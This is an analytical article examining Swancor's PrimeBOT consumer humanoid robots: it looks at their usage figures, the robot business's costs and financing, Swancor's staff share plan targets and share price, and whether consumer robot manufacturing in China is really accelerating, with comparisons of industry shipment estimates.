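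SoftBank's Pepper also started well, selling its first 1,000 consumer units in a minute. The robot cost about 200,000 yen, but the monthly fees came to several times that over three years. Many Peppers ended up greeting customers in shops and banks, where their appeal also wore off. SoftBank could infer very little from the early sell-out about how many more people would buy one.

Jibo cost $899 and could dance, tell jokes and recognise faces, while smart speakers answered questions and played music for much less. When Jibo's maker failed, owners learned that their robots would lose most of their functions once the servers shut down. Q1 owners may face a similar risk, because the robot's conversation and apps presumably depend on online services. A family that pays 20,000 yuan for one would be relying on Swancor to keep those services running.

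DoNews's October column says that Jibo, Kuri and Anki's Vector failed because owners had no reason to keep switching them on. That fits Jibo fairly well. But boredom can't have been the main cause for Kuri, because its maker stopped production in 2018 while customers were still waiting for their robots. Anki had sold toy robots in large numbers but closed in 2019 after a funding deal fell through, so a home robot can fail because its maker runs out of money, even when its customers are happy.

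PrimeBOT is building for a larger market than Pepper or the first Aibo had. If it kept up its average pace from the two weeks before the announcement, it would pass Pepper's total before the end of 2026 and the first Aibo's about a year later.

### Three hours a day

The first evidence on whether owners keep using their robots came with the announcement of the 10,000th. According to figures from Liu reported by 第一财经, more than 98 percent of the robots are active each month, the daily online peak is above 40 percent, the average time online is three hours a day, and each user interacts with the robot more than 100 times a day. DoNews reports the last two figures for the Q1 alone.

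Liu did not say how many robots these averages covered or define an active one. "Monthly active" usually means that somebody used the product at least once in the past 30 days. On 8 November that window went back to 10 October, nine days after the first deliveries. By that definition, any robot that an owner had set up since then was active, even if the family used it once and never again.

Only robots set up between 1 and 9 October could have counted as inactive. If these were a tenth of the total, a fifth of their owners could have abandoned them and the monthly figure would still have been 98 percent. The share set up in those nine days was probably small, because production was just beginning and, according to 浦东观察, deliveries started in only three cities.

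The online peak probably means that more than 40 percent of the robots are connected at the busiest moment of an average day. This is consistent with an average of three hours a day. For example, if 40 percent were online for seven and a half hours and none were online for the rest of the day, the average would be three hours. But a connected robot may be switched on without being used.

A user who speaks to the robot every ten seconds reaches a hundred interactions in about 17 minutes, or possibly sooner if PrimeBOT also counts a stroke on the head or a tap in the app. Seventeen minutes a day would still be a respectable habit, but it is much less than three hours.

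Shop robots could also raise the average, since visitors talk to them all day, and classroom robots may be just as busy. If one robot in 20 had 1,000 interactions a day, the other 19 would need only about 53 each for the average to reach 100. PrimeBOT says it tested its robots in more than 1,200 households, which sent in 35,000 suggestions, DoNews reported in October. If the figures include these enthusiastic families, their use may have raised the average further. The median for privately owned robots would be more informative than an average over all users.

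The figures suggest that most early buyers did not find the robots broken or dull within days, since the online peak and the number of interactions would probably be much lower if they had. The figures cannot show whether use is falling, because an expensive new toy can be expected to stay interesting for about five weeks.

### The hundredth day

A salesman with more than ten years in consumer robots told 易 that high return rates had long been a problem. He said customers expected the robots to be more intelligent or lost interest after a while, and many who missed the return deadline left the robot unused in a corner. He gave no figures and was talking about older products of a different kind, so his account suggests a risk for the Q1 but doesn't show that people are returning it.

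Peng has set a stricter test than any of the published figures. He told DoNews that amazing a user the first time is no longer hard, and that the real challenge is for the robot to still be in use and creating new habits on the hundredth day.

For the earliest customers, the hundredth day is 8 January 2027. For someone who received a robot on the day of the announcement, it is 15 February, shortly after the Lunar New Year, when children are home from school and use may be unusually high. PrimeBOT could answer Peng's question by publishing what share of the robots that private buyers received in the first week of October were used in the week around 8 January, and the median time spent using them. The total would have to include robots that owners had returned or resold.

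Independent reviews would also help, since Altman Solon's respondents said they trusted them, along with recommendations from friends and family, when deciding what to buy. The first owners will be able to give them by January.

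## What the robots cost Swancor and how investors priced the news

Swancor has to pay for its robots long before anyone can know whether owners will still use them after 100 days. In the first nine months of 2026, it lost 422 million yuan on revenue of 1.209 billion, compared with a profit of about 61 million in the same period of 2025. It had not yet booked any robot sales, so these figures include the cost of entering the business but no income from it.

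The loss has grown every quarter, from 41 million yuan in the first to about 125 million in the second and 255 million in the third. The resin business still earned 63.5 million yuan over the nine months, nearly 5 percent more than a year earlier. The rest of the group lost about 486 million.

Almost all of the change came from three kinds of cost, which 吕 compares with the year before:

| First nine months, million yuan | 2025 | 2026 |
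|---|---|---|
| Research and development | 30 | 384, of which 360 for robots |
| Selling and marketing | 29 | 109 |
| Administration | 43 | 105 |

Together these costs rose by 497 million yuan, while profit before tax fell by 498 million. Other items also changed, as Lü (吕) notes, but the robots account for most of the loss.

Swancor spent about 196 million yuan on robot research in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year, as its robot research team grew from 180 people to 295. It also spent about 78 million yuan of the marketing money that quarter, when PrimeBOT opened reservations and held its launch.

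Swancor's loss comes mostly from the cost of designing the robots, which it would have paid however many it built. In its half-year report, Swancor counted all research spending as an immediate cost, although accounting rules let companies spread some development costs over later years. The loss therefore doesn't show that Swancor loses money on each robot it sells.

According to the same report, Swancor budgeted 130 million yuan for the small humanoid (the Q1) and 110 million for the transformable robot (the T1). The combined budget comes to 24,000 yuan per robot if divided among 10,000 robots, which is more than the basic model sells for, and would come to 2,400 yuan if divided among 100,000.

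Swancor budgeted another 100 million yuan for a housework model but had spent only 12 million of it by June. By then, the seven robot projects had used 171 million of their combined budget of 405 million. If all of the third quarter's robot research spending went to these projects, they had used about nine-tenths of that budget by the end of September, and Swancor will soon have to raise the budgets or slow down.

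### A loan from the former parent

Swancor's largest new source of money is a loan of 450 million yuan from 上纬国际控股, the holding company that controlled Swancor before AgiBot's side took over and is still a shareholder. The interest rate is fixed at 1.7 percent, or 7.65 million yuan a year, and Swancor pays the interest and principal together when the loan falls due. Swancor may use the money only for its robot business, including research, the supply chain, production and marketing.

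Swancor's cash rose from 304 million yuan at the start of the year to 837 million on 30 September. The September figure included 450 million that Swancor had borrowed and 210 million that customers had paid in advance for robots. Without those two sums, it would have had about 177 million, less than it spent on robot research in the third quarter.

Shareholders' equity, which is what the company owns minus what it owes, fell by 31 percent to 930 million yuan. Yicai calculates that liabilities reached 67.64 percent of total assets, up from about 42 percent at the start of the year. If Swancor kept losing 255 million yuan a quarter, it would use up its equity in about 11 months, but robot sales should slow the losses, and the company can try to raise more capital.

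On 17 November, Swancor announced a government subsidy of 40 million yuan, which would pay for less than three weeks of robot research at the third quarter's rate of spending. Selling new shares could raise far more, so a high share price helps the robot business even before it earns anything. At the 19 November price of 159 yuan a share, an issue equal to 5 percent of the existing shares would raise about 3.2 billion yuan, seven times the loan.

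### Cheap hardware and paid content

Tian Hua, Swancor's chief executive, said at the September launch that personal robots would earn money from machine sales, subscriptions to content and apps, and services. Tian called the robot itself an entry point to AI and saw the larger future in content and applications, according to 第一财经. Moving early could also help, according to the half-year report, because the industry has no dominant company yet and one that wins users first may set the standard that others follow.

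Swancor has not published the cost of making one robot. A finance researcher whom 时代财经 quotes under the pseudonym Wang Nan thinks the cost may be high while production is ramping up, and that the 19,999 yuan price leaves little room for profit. This outsider's judgement is plausible but not based on a parts list. Swancor warns that the cost of key components depends on suppliers' capacity, raw materials and trade conditions.

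Swancor's earnings from its robots depend heavily on the unit cost. As a rough example, with an invented dealer discount of 15 percent, Swancor would receive about 15,000 yuan for a basic robot after sales tax. If the robot cost 12,000 yuan to build and deliver, also an invented figure, 3,000 yuan would be left. Sales of 30,000 robots would then contribute 90 million yuan, less than half of what Swancor spent on robot research in the third quarter. If the cost were above 15,000 yuan, Swancor would lose money on every basic robot.

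Subscriptions would take even longer to bring in significant revenue. If 10,000 owners each paid 30 yuan a month, the total would be 3.6 million yuan a year, less than two days of spending on robot research at the third-quarter rate. Covering that spending would take about 2.2 million subscribers, before deducting tax and content partners' share. The plan therefore depends on selling a very large number of robots first, which is a good reason to keep prices low.

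It also depends on content that people can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Securities Times reported on 4 December that an education agent from Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, would come to the Q1 and T1 in a software update. The agent can answer photographed homework questions and mark exercises, which is close to what the parent in the Shenzhen shopping centre wanted. But ByteDance's study app, 豆包爱学, already has the same functions, so PrimeBOT may find it hard to charge extra for them.

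### What the staff share plan demands

Swancor published a draft share plan for its staff on 14 August, the same day as its half-year results. According to 金融界's *上纬新材：拟推806.72万股限制性股票激励计划* (2026), the plan would let 347 people buy up to 8.07 million shares, 2 percent of the company, at 91.85 yuan each. They can buy only if the company meets its targets.

证券市场周刊's *万台机器人下线、股价屡创新高* (2026) gives the fullest account of those targets. The targets apply to business that Swancor has started since the change of control, which so far is robots. The last row of the table is an illustration, not part of the plan.

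| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot revenue | At least 25% of group revenue | At least 160% above 2026 | At least 700% above 2026 |
| New applications for invention patents | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Research spending | At least 40% of robot revenue | Up at least 100% | Up at least 300% |
| Robots needed, at the basic price | About 30,000 | About 79,000 | About 243,000 |

If resin brings in *M* and robots bring in *R*, the first target requires

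*R* / (*M* + *R*) ≥ 0.25, so *R* ≥ *M* / 3

With about 1.6 billion yuan from resin, that gives the 540 million yuan, or roughly 30,000 basic robots, that Swancor needs in 2026.

The illustration assumes that resin sales hold at their third-quarter pace and that Swancor receives the full retail price less sales tax, sells only basic models and has no other new business. If dealers paid 15 percent less, Swancor would need to sell nearly 36,000 robots. If half of the robots were T1 Pros sold at full price, about 24,000 would be enough. Weaker resin sales would make the target easier to reach, because it is a quarter of total sales.

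An increase of 700 percent means eight times the 2026 figure. In the illustration, robot revenue would rise to 1.4 billion yuan in 2027 and 4.3 billion in 2028. If Swancor beats its 2026 target, the later targets also rise.

Under the plan, nobody can buy a year's shares if the company misses any of that year's three targets. The patent target may be the tightest in 2026, because Swancor had filed about 55 applications for robot inventions by the end of September and would need 45 more in the last quarter, almost twice as many as it filed in the third. However, the company has much more control over how many applications it files than over whether it sells 30,000 robots.

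Wei (2026) points out in *China's Swancor Swings to First-Half Loss, Targets Sevenfold Robot Revenue Increase* that the plan sets no profit target. Staff could therefore meet every target while the robot business kept losing money. The plan also requires heavy spending. If Swancor spends as much on robot research in the fourth quarter as in the third, its total for 2026 will be about 556 million yuan. Doubling that in 2027, as the plan seems to require, would use up nearly 80 percent of that year's robot revenue in the illustration.

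### The share price

Investors priced in a robot business before Swancor had a robot to show them. The shares cost about 7.8 yuan in early July 2025, and Swancor announced the bid from AgiBot's side on 8 July. The Q1 was still a prototype when its first video came out on 31 December. By then, the share price had risen by 1,537 percent, according to a company warning carried by Zhitong Finance.

| Date | Price in yuan | Circumstances |
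|---|---|---|
| Early July 2025 | About 7.8 | Before the bid |
| 31 December 2025 | 127.37 | First video of the Q1 |
| 17 August 2026 | 171.38 | First trading day after the half-year loss |
| 6 November | 180.02 | Last trading day before the 10,000th robot |
| 9 November | 216.02 | Up by the daily limit of 20% |
| 11 November | 240.31 | After a record of 244.20 during the day |
| 19 November | 159.00 | Below the price before the announcement |
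| 23 November | 178.99 | Up by the daily limit again |
| 27 November, 14:20 | 190.32 | At the limit during a broad market rally |

Swancor trades on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies that normally limits daily price moves to 20 percent. On Monday 9 November, the first trading day after the announcement, the share price rose by the full 20 percent in 12 minutes. The limit can leave buyers waiting until the next morning, but the price rose only 1.3 percent on Tuesday. It rose another 9.8 percent on Wednesday, which took the company's market value to 96.9 billion yuan.

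Monday's rise alone added about 14.5 billion yuan to Swancor's value. All 10,000 robots together were worth 200 million yuan at the basic retail price, far too little to explain the rise.

Six trading days after Wednesday's peak, the shares had lost a third of their value and were 12 percent below their price before the announcement. They then recovered, but the recovery seems to have had little to do with PrimeBOT. Other robot shares also rose sharply on 23 November, and on 27 November Securities Times counted 615 rising shares on the STAR Market and two falling ones.

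A small supply of tradable shares probably makes these swings larger. The ten largest holders of tradable shares owned 86.45 percent of them at the end of September, according to 证券市场周刊. About 3 percent of Swancor's shares changed hands on 23 November. If the ten largest holders did not trade, that was almost a quarter of the shares held by everyone else. The 96.9 billion yuan figure applies the share price set by these few trades to all 403 million shares, and AgiBot's side could not have sold its stake at close to that price.

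### The overheating warning

Swancor's 9 November risk warning also said that its shares had recently risen by more than 100 percent and might have overheated in the short term. The company put its price-earnings ratio on 6 November at 1,767.36, compared with an average of 19.57 for chemical companies, National Business Daily reported.

A price-earnings ratio is a company's market value divided by its yearly profit. Swancor was worth 72.6 billion yuan on 6 November, so a ratio of 1,767 implies a profit of about 41 million. This is almost certainly the profit for 2025, when the resin business earned 51.6 million yuan. Subtracting the roughly 10.6 million that Swancor had spent on its robot projects before 2026 leaves 41 million. The ratio can't be based on the latest 12 months, because Swancor made a large loss over that period.

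The ratio therefore compares a share price from November 2026 with profits from before spending on robots rose sharply. The chemical industry's average uses profits from the latest 12 months, and on that basis Swancor has no meaningful ratio. The figure of 1,767 shows that the resin business cannot justify the price, but it doesn't help investors estimate what the robots are worth.

The warning's other figure, a rise of "more than 100 percent", is more informative. Even if that rise included the jump on 9 November, the share price must have started at 108 yuan or less, so at least two-thirds of the rise came before Swancor announced the 10,000th robot. Some of that earlier rise may have been a response to the 5,000th robot on 25 October, but humanoid robot shares in general were also surging in late October.

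Swancor had been trying to calm investors for months. In July, when its shares were already far above where they started 2025, the company said in a risk notice that the price had departed from its current fundamentals.

### A new product category or a price ahead of income

On a favourable reading, investors are betting on a new kind of consumer product. Past profits are a poor guide to such a company's prospects, especially if it books all its research costs at once. An investor who thinks personal robots will become as common as tablets could reasonably pay for Swancor's early start, its factory partners and its ties to AgiBot. In that case the 10,000th robot is important news, because it reduces the risk that the company can't build the product in quantity.

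The value investors placed on the robot business is harder to defend. At the chemical industry's average ratio, the resin business would be worth about 1.7 billion yuan, less than 2 percent of Swancor's value on 11 November. Investors were therefore valuing the robot business at the other 95 billion. If a mature robot business were worth 30 times its yearly profit and kept 10 percent of its revenue as profit, it would need to bring in about 32 billion yuan a year to be worth that much, equivalent to sales of 1.8 million basic robots. Swancor's target for 2028 works out at about 243,000. App income would reduce the number of robots needed, but the return investors would want for waiting would increase it.

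An analyst at an international bank in Hong Kong, whom 时代财经 calls by the pseudonym Li Dan, said investors were paying for real orders and deliveries as well as working mass production. Swancor had published neither order nor delivery figures when its shares peaked.

The timing also counts against the favourable reading. Most of the long rise came in 2025, when investors knew that AgiBot's side was taking over but had not seen a consumer robot. The buyer had also promised not to use Swancor for a backdoor listing. The price looks much more like a bet on AgiBot's involvement and on robot shares in general than a judgement of the Q1 and T1. It rose far ahead of any robot income, and the quick reversal in November suggests that the 10,000th robot prompted traders to buy but changed few minds about what the company was worth.

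## Whether consumer robot manufacturing in China is accelerating

Global Times drew a larger conclusion from the 10,000th robot than investors did in the end. According to its headline, large-scale manufacturing of consumer embodied AI is accelerating. That is a claim about a whole industry, made on the news of one company. Zhang doesn't set the argument out step by step, but the article relies on three points:

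1. PrimeBOT went from 5,000 robots to 10,000 in two weeks.
2. Other Chinese makers are also producing and shipping far more robots than before.
3. The robots are consumer products.

PrimeBOT and the other makers are all growing, but the others sell very few of their robots to households, so their growth is weak evidence about consumer robots.

### PrimeBOT's own pace

Production accelerates only if the number of robots made per day goes up. The total can double at a constant rate. For example, a factory that makes 200 robots every day goes from 5,000 to 10,000 in 25 days.

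PrimeBOT's production accelerated, by its own account, from an average of 167 robots a day for the first 5,000 to 357 a day for the next 5,000. But almost any new factory would speed up in the same way, because it starts from zero. Each doubling of the total will also take longer unless the daily rate keeps rising. At 357 a day, going from 10,000 to 20,000 takes 28 days, and the next doubling takes 56.

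The weeks after the announcement are therefore a better test of acceleration than the weeks before it. At the same pace, PrimeBOT would reach its 15,000th robot on 22 November and its 20,000th on 6 December.

### What the other makers have built

AgiBot is the easiest maker to compare because it has published a running total. It announced its 5,000th robot in *AGIBOT Announces the Rollout of Its 5,000th Mass-Produced Humanoid Robot* (2025) and its 10,000th in *AGIBOT Reaches 10,000 Units as Real-World Demand for Robots Accelerates* (2026). Gasgoo's *AgiBot's 15,000th Embodied Robot Officially Rolls Off Production Line* (2026) adds the dates of the 1,000th and 15,000th, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) gives the total for September.

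| AgiBot's total | Date | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | January 2025 | |
| 5,000 | 8 December 2025 | About 12 |
| 10,000 | 30 March 2026 | About 45 |
| 15,000 | 28 June 2026 | About 56 |
| 20,000 | September 2026 | 53 to 77, depending on the day |

AgiBot's daily output roughly quadrupled in the winter of 2025–26. It has risen much more slowly since then and may not have risen at all over the summer. In its best fortnight, PrimeBOT produced robots about six times as fast as AgiBot did on average in the spring, though PrimeBOT's Q1 robot is much smaller than most of AgiBot's machines.

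AgiBot also claims a capacity of more than 100,000 robots a year, according to Gasgoo. That would be about 274 a day, five times its daily output in the spring. Gasgoo describes this capacity as flexible and driven by orders, so it presumably includes suppliers' lines that AgiBot could book if needed.

Other makers' announcements mix capacity, output and sales in the same way:

| Maker | Figure | What it measures |
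|---|---|---|
| Unitree | 10,000 to 20,000 G1s since May 2024 | Output |
| UBTECH, Liuzhou plant | 10,000 a year | Capacity |
| UBTECH | 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026 | Sales |
| EngineAI, Shenzhen plant | One robot every 15 minutes, "10,000-unit" capability | Capacity |

Zhang attributes the Unitree figure to the company's founder, Wang Xingxing. That range is too wide to measure a change of pace, but sales and shipment figures narrow it. Unitree sold 5,215 humanoids of all models in 2025, according to its prospectus as cited in Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China's humanoid robot makers explained* (2026). It shipped between 5,900 and a little over 7,000 in the first half of 2026, depending on who counted, and about 4,200 in the third quarter. These figures add up to 15,000 to 16,500 humanoids in 21 months, with a clear rise in the latest quarter.

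UBTECH wanted to make 10,000 full-size humanoids in 2026, according to KrASIA's *UBTech’s full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026*, but it had sold only 921 by the end of June. Those sales are also small compared with the capacity of its Liuzhou factory, though that comparison is slightly unfair because the company presented the plant in September, after the half-year had ended. TechRadar's *China’s UBTech opens world-first factory that builds a humanoid robot* adds that the plant makes the Walker S and Cruzr series, which are not consumer products.

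UBTECH's shipments have since sped up. The company accounted for 19.8 percent of third-quarter shipments, according to Modern Robotics & A.I., which used figures from the market research firm Counterpoint. That comes to about 3,200 robots, more than three times as many as UBTECH shipped in the previous six months.

EngineAI has the least evidence for its claim. In *EngineAI Launches Shenzhen Intelligent Manufacturing Base* (2026), EngineAI's chief executive says the company built hundreds of its PM01 model in 2025 and has now made a "qualitative leap toward a 10,000-unit delivery capability". At one robot every 15 minutes, 10,000 robots would take 2,500 hours, or 313 eight-hour days. EngineAI was not among Counterpoint's five largest makers in the first half, and the fifth-largest, Leju, shipped only 650 robots.

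The other makers are growing, but much more slowly than their capacity figures suggest. Robot counts also don't reflect how different the products are. UBTECH earned 590 million yuan in six months from 921 full-size humanoids and related services. The 10,000 robots PrimeBOT has built were worth about 200 million yuan at the basic retail price, or about a third of that revenue.

### Why the totals disagree

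Estimates of how many humanoids there are differ by a factor of two. These all cover the first half of 2026:

| Who counted | Robots | What they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | About 19,100 | Shipments worldwide |
| Counterpoint | Over 22,000 | Shipments worldwide |
| IDC | Nearly 25,000 | Shipments worldwide |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Over 30,000 | Shipments by Chinese makers |
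| China's industry ministry | Over 40,000 | Output in China |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | Over 40,000 | Shipments from China |

The ministry's figure comes from Ke Jixin, a vice-minister of industry and information technology. In mid-July, Ke told a standards meeting in Shangyu that China had produced about 20,000 humanoids in 2025 and more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026, and that the full year would probably pass 100,000. C114's *工信部：我国人形机器人今年产量或将超过10万台* (2026) reports the remarks without defining a humanoid, listing the makers or giving a method. Gan Xiaobin, a deputy head of the ministry's science and technology department, had already given the 100,000 forecast on 7 July. Xinhua reports that Gan was talking about complete machines, so the ministry is at least not counting separate arms and hands.

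Five weeks after Ke spoke, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reported that China had shipped more than 40,000 humanoids and held 97 percent of the world market. The figures came from the Committee of 100, an industry body that presented its annual report at a robot conference in Beijing. The committee may have done its own count, but it seems to have taken the 40,000 from Ke, who was referring to output, not shipments, and the 97 percent from Smart Analytics Global, which had published it earlier that month. Together the two figures imply a world total of about 41,000, more than twice what Smart Analytics Global found.

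The usual explanation for the gap between 40,000 and 19,100 is that factories build robots before they ship them. Makers also keep some robots for tests, demonstrations and collecting training data. Investment banks may deliberately exclude these machines. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China counts only sales to outside customers, not prototypes, trials ahead of orders or internal use, according to an article carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). In June, Fortune (2026) reported that the bank expected about 28,000 sales in 2026. That is little more than a quarter of the ministry's 100,000.

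Stock and internal use can't explain all of the gap between production and shipments, though. AgiBot's milestones suggest that it built about 9,000 robots in the first half, and the research firms think it shipped between 8,400 and 9,700, so it has no large stock of unsold robots. If the ministry's figure is right, the other Chinese makers built about 31,000 robots, two or three times as many as they shipped. Their shipments were only about 10,000 by Smart Analytics Global's count, and perhaps 15,000 by IDC's.

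More likely, the ministry uses a broader definition that includes small educational robots or simpler wheeled ones, which the research firms leave out. The gap has also grown. The ministry's figure for 2025, 20,000, was close to the worldwide total of over 18,000 in IDC (2026), but its figure for the first half of 2026 was 60 percent higher than IDC's. Either the ministry began to count more kinds of robot, or unsold stock built up at the smaller makers, which would be bad news for the industry. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

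The research firms disagree mostly about the size of shipments. Forbes noted that Counterpoint and Smart Analytics Global rank the same five makers in the same order. Many of the estimates rely on company reports, which are not always consistent. On 30 September AgiBot told 第一财经 that it had shipped more than 8,600 robots in the first half, 35 percent of the world total, which fits IDC's count. A month later it cited Counterpoint's figure of 9,700 to Global Times. It is odd that AgiBot cites outside estimates, since it must know how many robots it shipped.

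Smart Analytics Global's 97 percent and IDC's 77.9 percent measure different things. The first is the share of robots made by Chinese companies, wherever they were shipped, and the second is the share shipped to customers in China. Both can be true if Chinese companies export about a fifth of their humanoids.

### Whether the totals include PrimeBOT

None of the first-half figures include PrimeBOT's robots, and the third-quarter figures almost certainly don't either, because customers received the first robots on 1 October.

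The Q1's height of 88 cm probably won't stop research firms from counting it as a humanoid. Counterpoint has discussed Noetix's Bumi, which is only 6 cm taller, as an example of a cheap humanoid, according to Daily Maverick. The T1's wheels are not an obvious obstacle either, since Counterpoint Research's (2026) first-half report includes Galbot and AgiBot's G series, which move on wheels. The T1's second, four-legged shape might be an obstacle, and none of these firms seems to have published a rule for a robot that is a humanoid only some of the time.

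AgiBot's totals so far do not include PrimeBOT's robots. AgiBot said its first 5,000 robots consisted of 1,742 from the A series, 1,846 from the X series and 1,412 from the G series. Counterpoint lists the same three series for the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's list for June adds a four-legged series, and Gasgoo calls the 15,000th an "embodied robot", whereas AgiBot's earlier announcements said "humanoid", so some of the later robots may be robot dogs. PrimeBOT had not started mass production by then.

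Fourth-quarter shipment figures could be harder to interpret. In the summer, AgiBot expected to ship 40,000 to 50,000 robots in 2026, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*. By Counterpoint's figures, it had shipped about 14,300 by the end of September. To reach even 40,000, it would need to ship nearly 26,000 more in three months, over five times its third-quarter number. That looks out of reach unless AgiBot adds PrimeBOT's robots to its own. At its best pace, PrimeBOT would build about 29,000 by the end of December, more than enough to close the gap. AgiBot has given no sign that its forecast included those robots, but readers of its year-end total should check whether the total does. If a research firm accepted a combined figure from AgiBot and also listed Swancor separately, it would count the same robots twice.

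### How many of the robots are for consumers

Humanoid shipments are clearly accelerating. In its latest data, released in early December, Counterpoint counted more than 16,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the first nine months, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). The quarterly average in the first half was about 11,000. In August, Counterpoint had forecast just over 50,000 for the whole year, a total that makers can now reach by shipping only about 12,000 in the last quarter.

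Very few of those robots went to families. Counterpoint divides first-half shipments by use:

- shows, data collection and research together: more than 60 percent
- service and guidance: about 19 percent
- manufacturing: 13 percent
- warehouses and logistics: 5 percent

That leaves less than 3 percent, or about 660 robots, for everything else. Counterpoint has no category for homes. It may have counted some family purchases as entertainment, but companies rent out most of the robots in that category for performances.

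Smart Analytics Global similarly found that industrial and commercial customers took more than 70 percent of shipments in the first half, up from about 50 percent a year earlier, TechNode reports. Shipments to other customers still grew, from about 2,500 robots to at most 5,700, but those customers presumably include universities and schools. The share that could have gone to consumers therefore shrank during the fastest growth the industry has seen.

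IDC's breakdown appears to contradict this mostly because the two firms categorise the same robots differently. IDC attributes 69 percent of first-half shipments to research, education, shows and government data centres, down from 83.8 percent in 2025. It counts a humanoid that dances at the opening of a shopping centre as a performance, while Smart Analytics Global probably counts it as a commercial use.

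Most of the growth in Counterpoint's third-quarter summary came from shops, theme parks and public places, as DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) also reports. The Chinese brief describes these robots as serving consumers, which is easy to misread as consumer sales, but consumers use these robots without buying them. For example, AgiBot and the theme park company Chimelong have put more than 300 humanoids and robot dogs to work in a park, where visitors enjoy them but the park operator decides whether to order more.

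Wang Xingxing of Unitree expects this to continue, according to Zhang, with commercial services taking up robots faster than households or industry. The same article presents consumer manufacturing as accelerating, and Zhang doesn't comment on the tension between that claim and Wang's forecast. 师天浩观察 reports that experts interviewed by the magazine Outlook mostly expect a similar order, with factories and businesses first, then a few well-off homes that want simple chores done, then everyone else. Their forecast is about robots that do housework, so it doesn't rule out a market for one that doesn't, but it does mean that PrimeBOT can't count on the rest of the industry to build that market.

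UBTECH's U1 is the other large consumer project, but it is a borderline consumer product. UBTECH sells it as a companion, while Modern Robotics & A.I. describes it as a robot for reception and guidance work.

Growth is unremarkable in service robots, an older and much larger category that appears to consist largely of household machines such as robot vacuums. China made about 10.5 million of them in 2024, according to official statistics, so PrimeBOT's 10,000 would be about 0.1 percent of that year's output. Service robot output rose 11.9 percent in the first half of 2026, against 28 percent for industrial robots, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *我国人形机器人整机产品超全球半数* (2026).

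Production of consumer humanoids has risen from almost nothing to several hundred a day, and nearly all of the known increase comes from PrimeBOT. If the company ships 20,000 robots in the fourth quarter and Counterpoint counts them, the world total could more than double in that quarter. The chart would show a consumer boom, but PrimeBOT's dealers would account for most of it.

### What is driving the growth

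The unnamed analysts Zhang cites credit government support, plentiful funding and China's broad manufacturing base. The evidence is strongest for the manufacturing base. AgiBot took more than two years to make its first 5,000 robots and about six months to make the next 10,000. Zhan Kun, AgiBot's head of supply chain, attributes the speedup largely to new suppliers that already knew how to manufacture at scale. Car-industry suppliers and listed companies made up about 60 percent of the suppliers AgiBot added in 2025.

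PrimeBOT followed the same route with Lens, which came from consumer electronics, and Huguang, which came from car wiring. *人形机器人将迎产业化关键节点* (刘, 2026), an article for Yangcheng Evening News, compares the robot industry to China's electric car industry, which also began with high costs and rival designs and grew once suppliers, standards, policy and a market were all in place. Robot makers can now use its factories for motors, batteries and control systems. The comparison works well for supply but less well for demand, because people who bought an electric car already knew what a car was for.

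The Chinese government's five-year plan for 2026–2030 promotes humanoid robots, among other technologies, and a national AI investment fund is meant to attract private money. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued "AI Plus" guidelines that cover both consumption and industry and list intelligent robots, AI phones and smart home devices as products to develop. These guidelines are the policy closest to PrimeBOT's business, but they set general goals and don't subsidize families' robot purchases.

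IDC reports that local governments, industrial parks and state-owned companies have also supported the industry by buying robots, and that government data-collection centres remain an important destination for new robots. In these centres, people guide robots through tasks to produce training data. These purchases bring makers revenue, but officials can start or stop them faster than a household market can grow or shrink. They explain some of the growth in humanoids but hardly any of PrimeBOT's growth.

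Investment has contributed more to the growth of robot manufacturing than any other cause, but it is now the least reliable of them. Chinese companies in embodied AI raised 93.5 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to the data firm IT Juzi. In the third quarter they raised about 33.3 billion, nearly 30 percent below the quarterly average for the first half, by a count that 第一财经 calls incomplete. Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Investment Cools in Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported only two rounds of more than a billion yuan from the start of October to mid-November, compared with 25 in the first half. Companies often announce funding weeks after agreeing to it, so the latest figures may rise.

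### Are there too many robots?

The same growth could also be the start of a glut. Li Chao, spokeswoman for China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said in November 2025 that the country had more than 150 humanoid robot makers, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries. She warned against letting very similar products flood the market and squeeze out research and development.

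The makers did not slow down, and by July 2026 Chinese companies had developed more than 400 humanoid models, over half the world's total. Wang Weiming, the industry ministry's chief engineer, presented this as a sign of strength at a press conference. But 400 models for a market of a few tens of thousands of robots is close to what the planning agency had warned about. The Spanish newspaper El País now puts the number of makers at more than 200, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

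Oversupply means companies make more than customers will buy at a price that covers the cost. Capacity is the clearest warning sign. AgiBot claims it can make 100,000 robots a year, already more than the whole world would take at the third-quarter pace of about 64,000 a year. Lens has promised PrimeBOT capacity for 240,000 a year. Much of this capacity exists only as an offer from suppliers, who can go back to making phone parts or car wiring, so it is less dangerous than idle steel mills. Still, Zhan Kun of AgiBot says manufacturing capacity is no longer the main bottleneck; the industry lacks profitable uses for its robots.

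Profits are mixed. *宇树发布上市后首份财报* (杜, 2026), in the business magazine Caixin, reports that Unitree's revenue rose 70 percent in the third quarter while its profit before tax fell 28 percent. Falling prices or higher research spending could explain the drop in profit. UBTECH's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose to 44.7 percent in the first half, which would be unusual in a glut, though the company still lost money overall. According to 第一财经, a report co-published by an institute of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank, concluded that most parts of the industry were growing but not yet profitable.

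Investors have become more careful. Two makers, Leju and Fine Motion, halted their plans to list in September. The research firm GGII expects at least 15 percent of Chinese humanoid makers to fail or find a buyer within three years. 第一财经 also mentions reports that some companies, which it doesn't name, had inflated robot sales. If that is true, it affects the shipment totals too, because the research firms depend partly on what the makers tell them.

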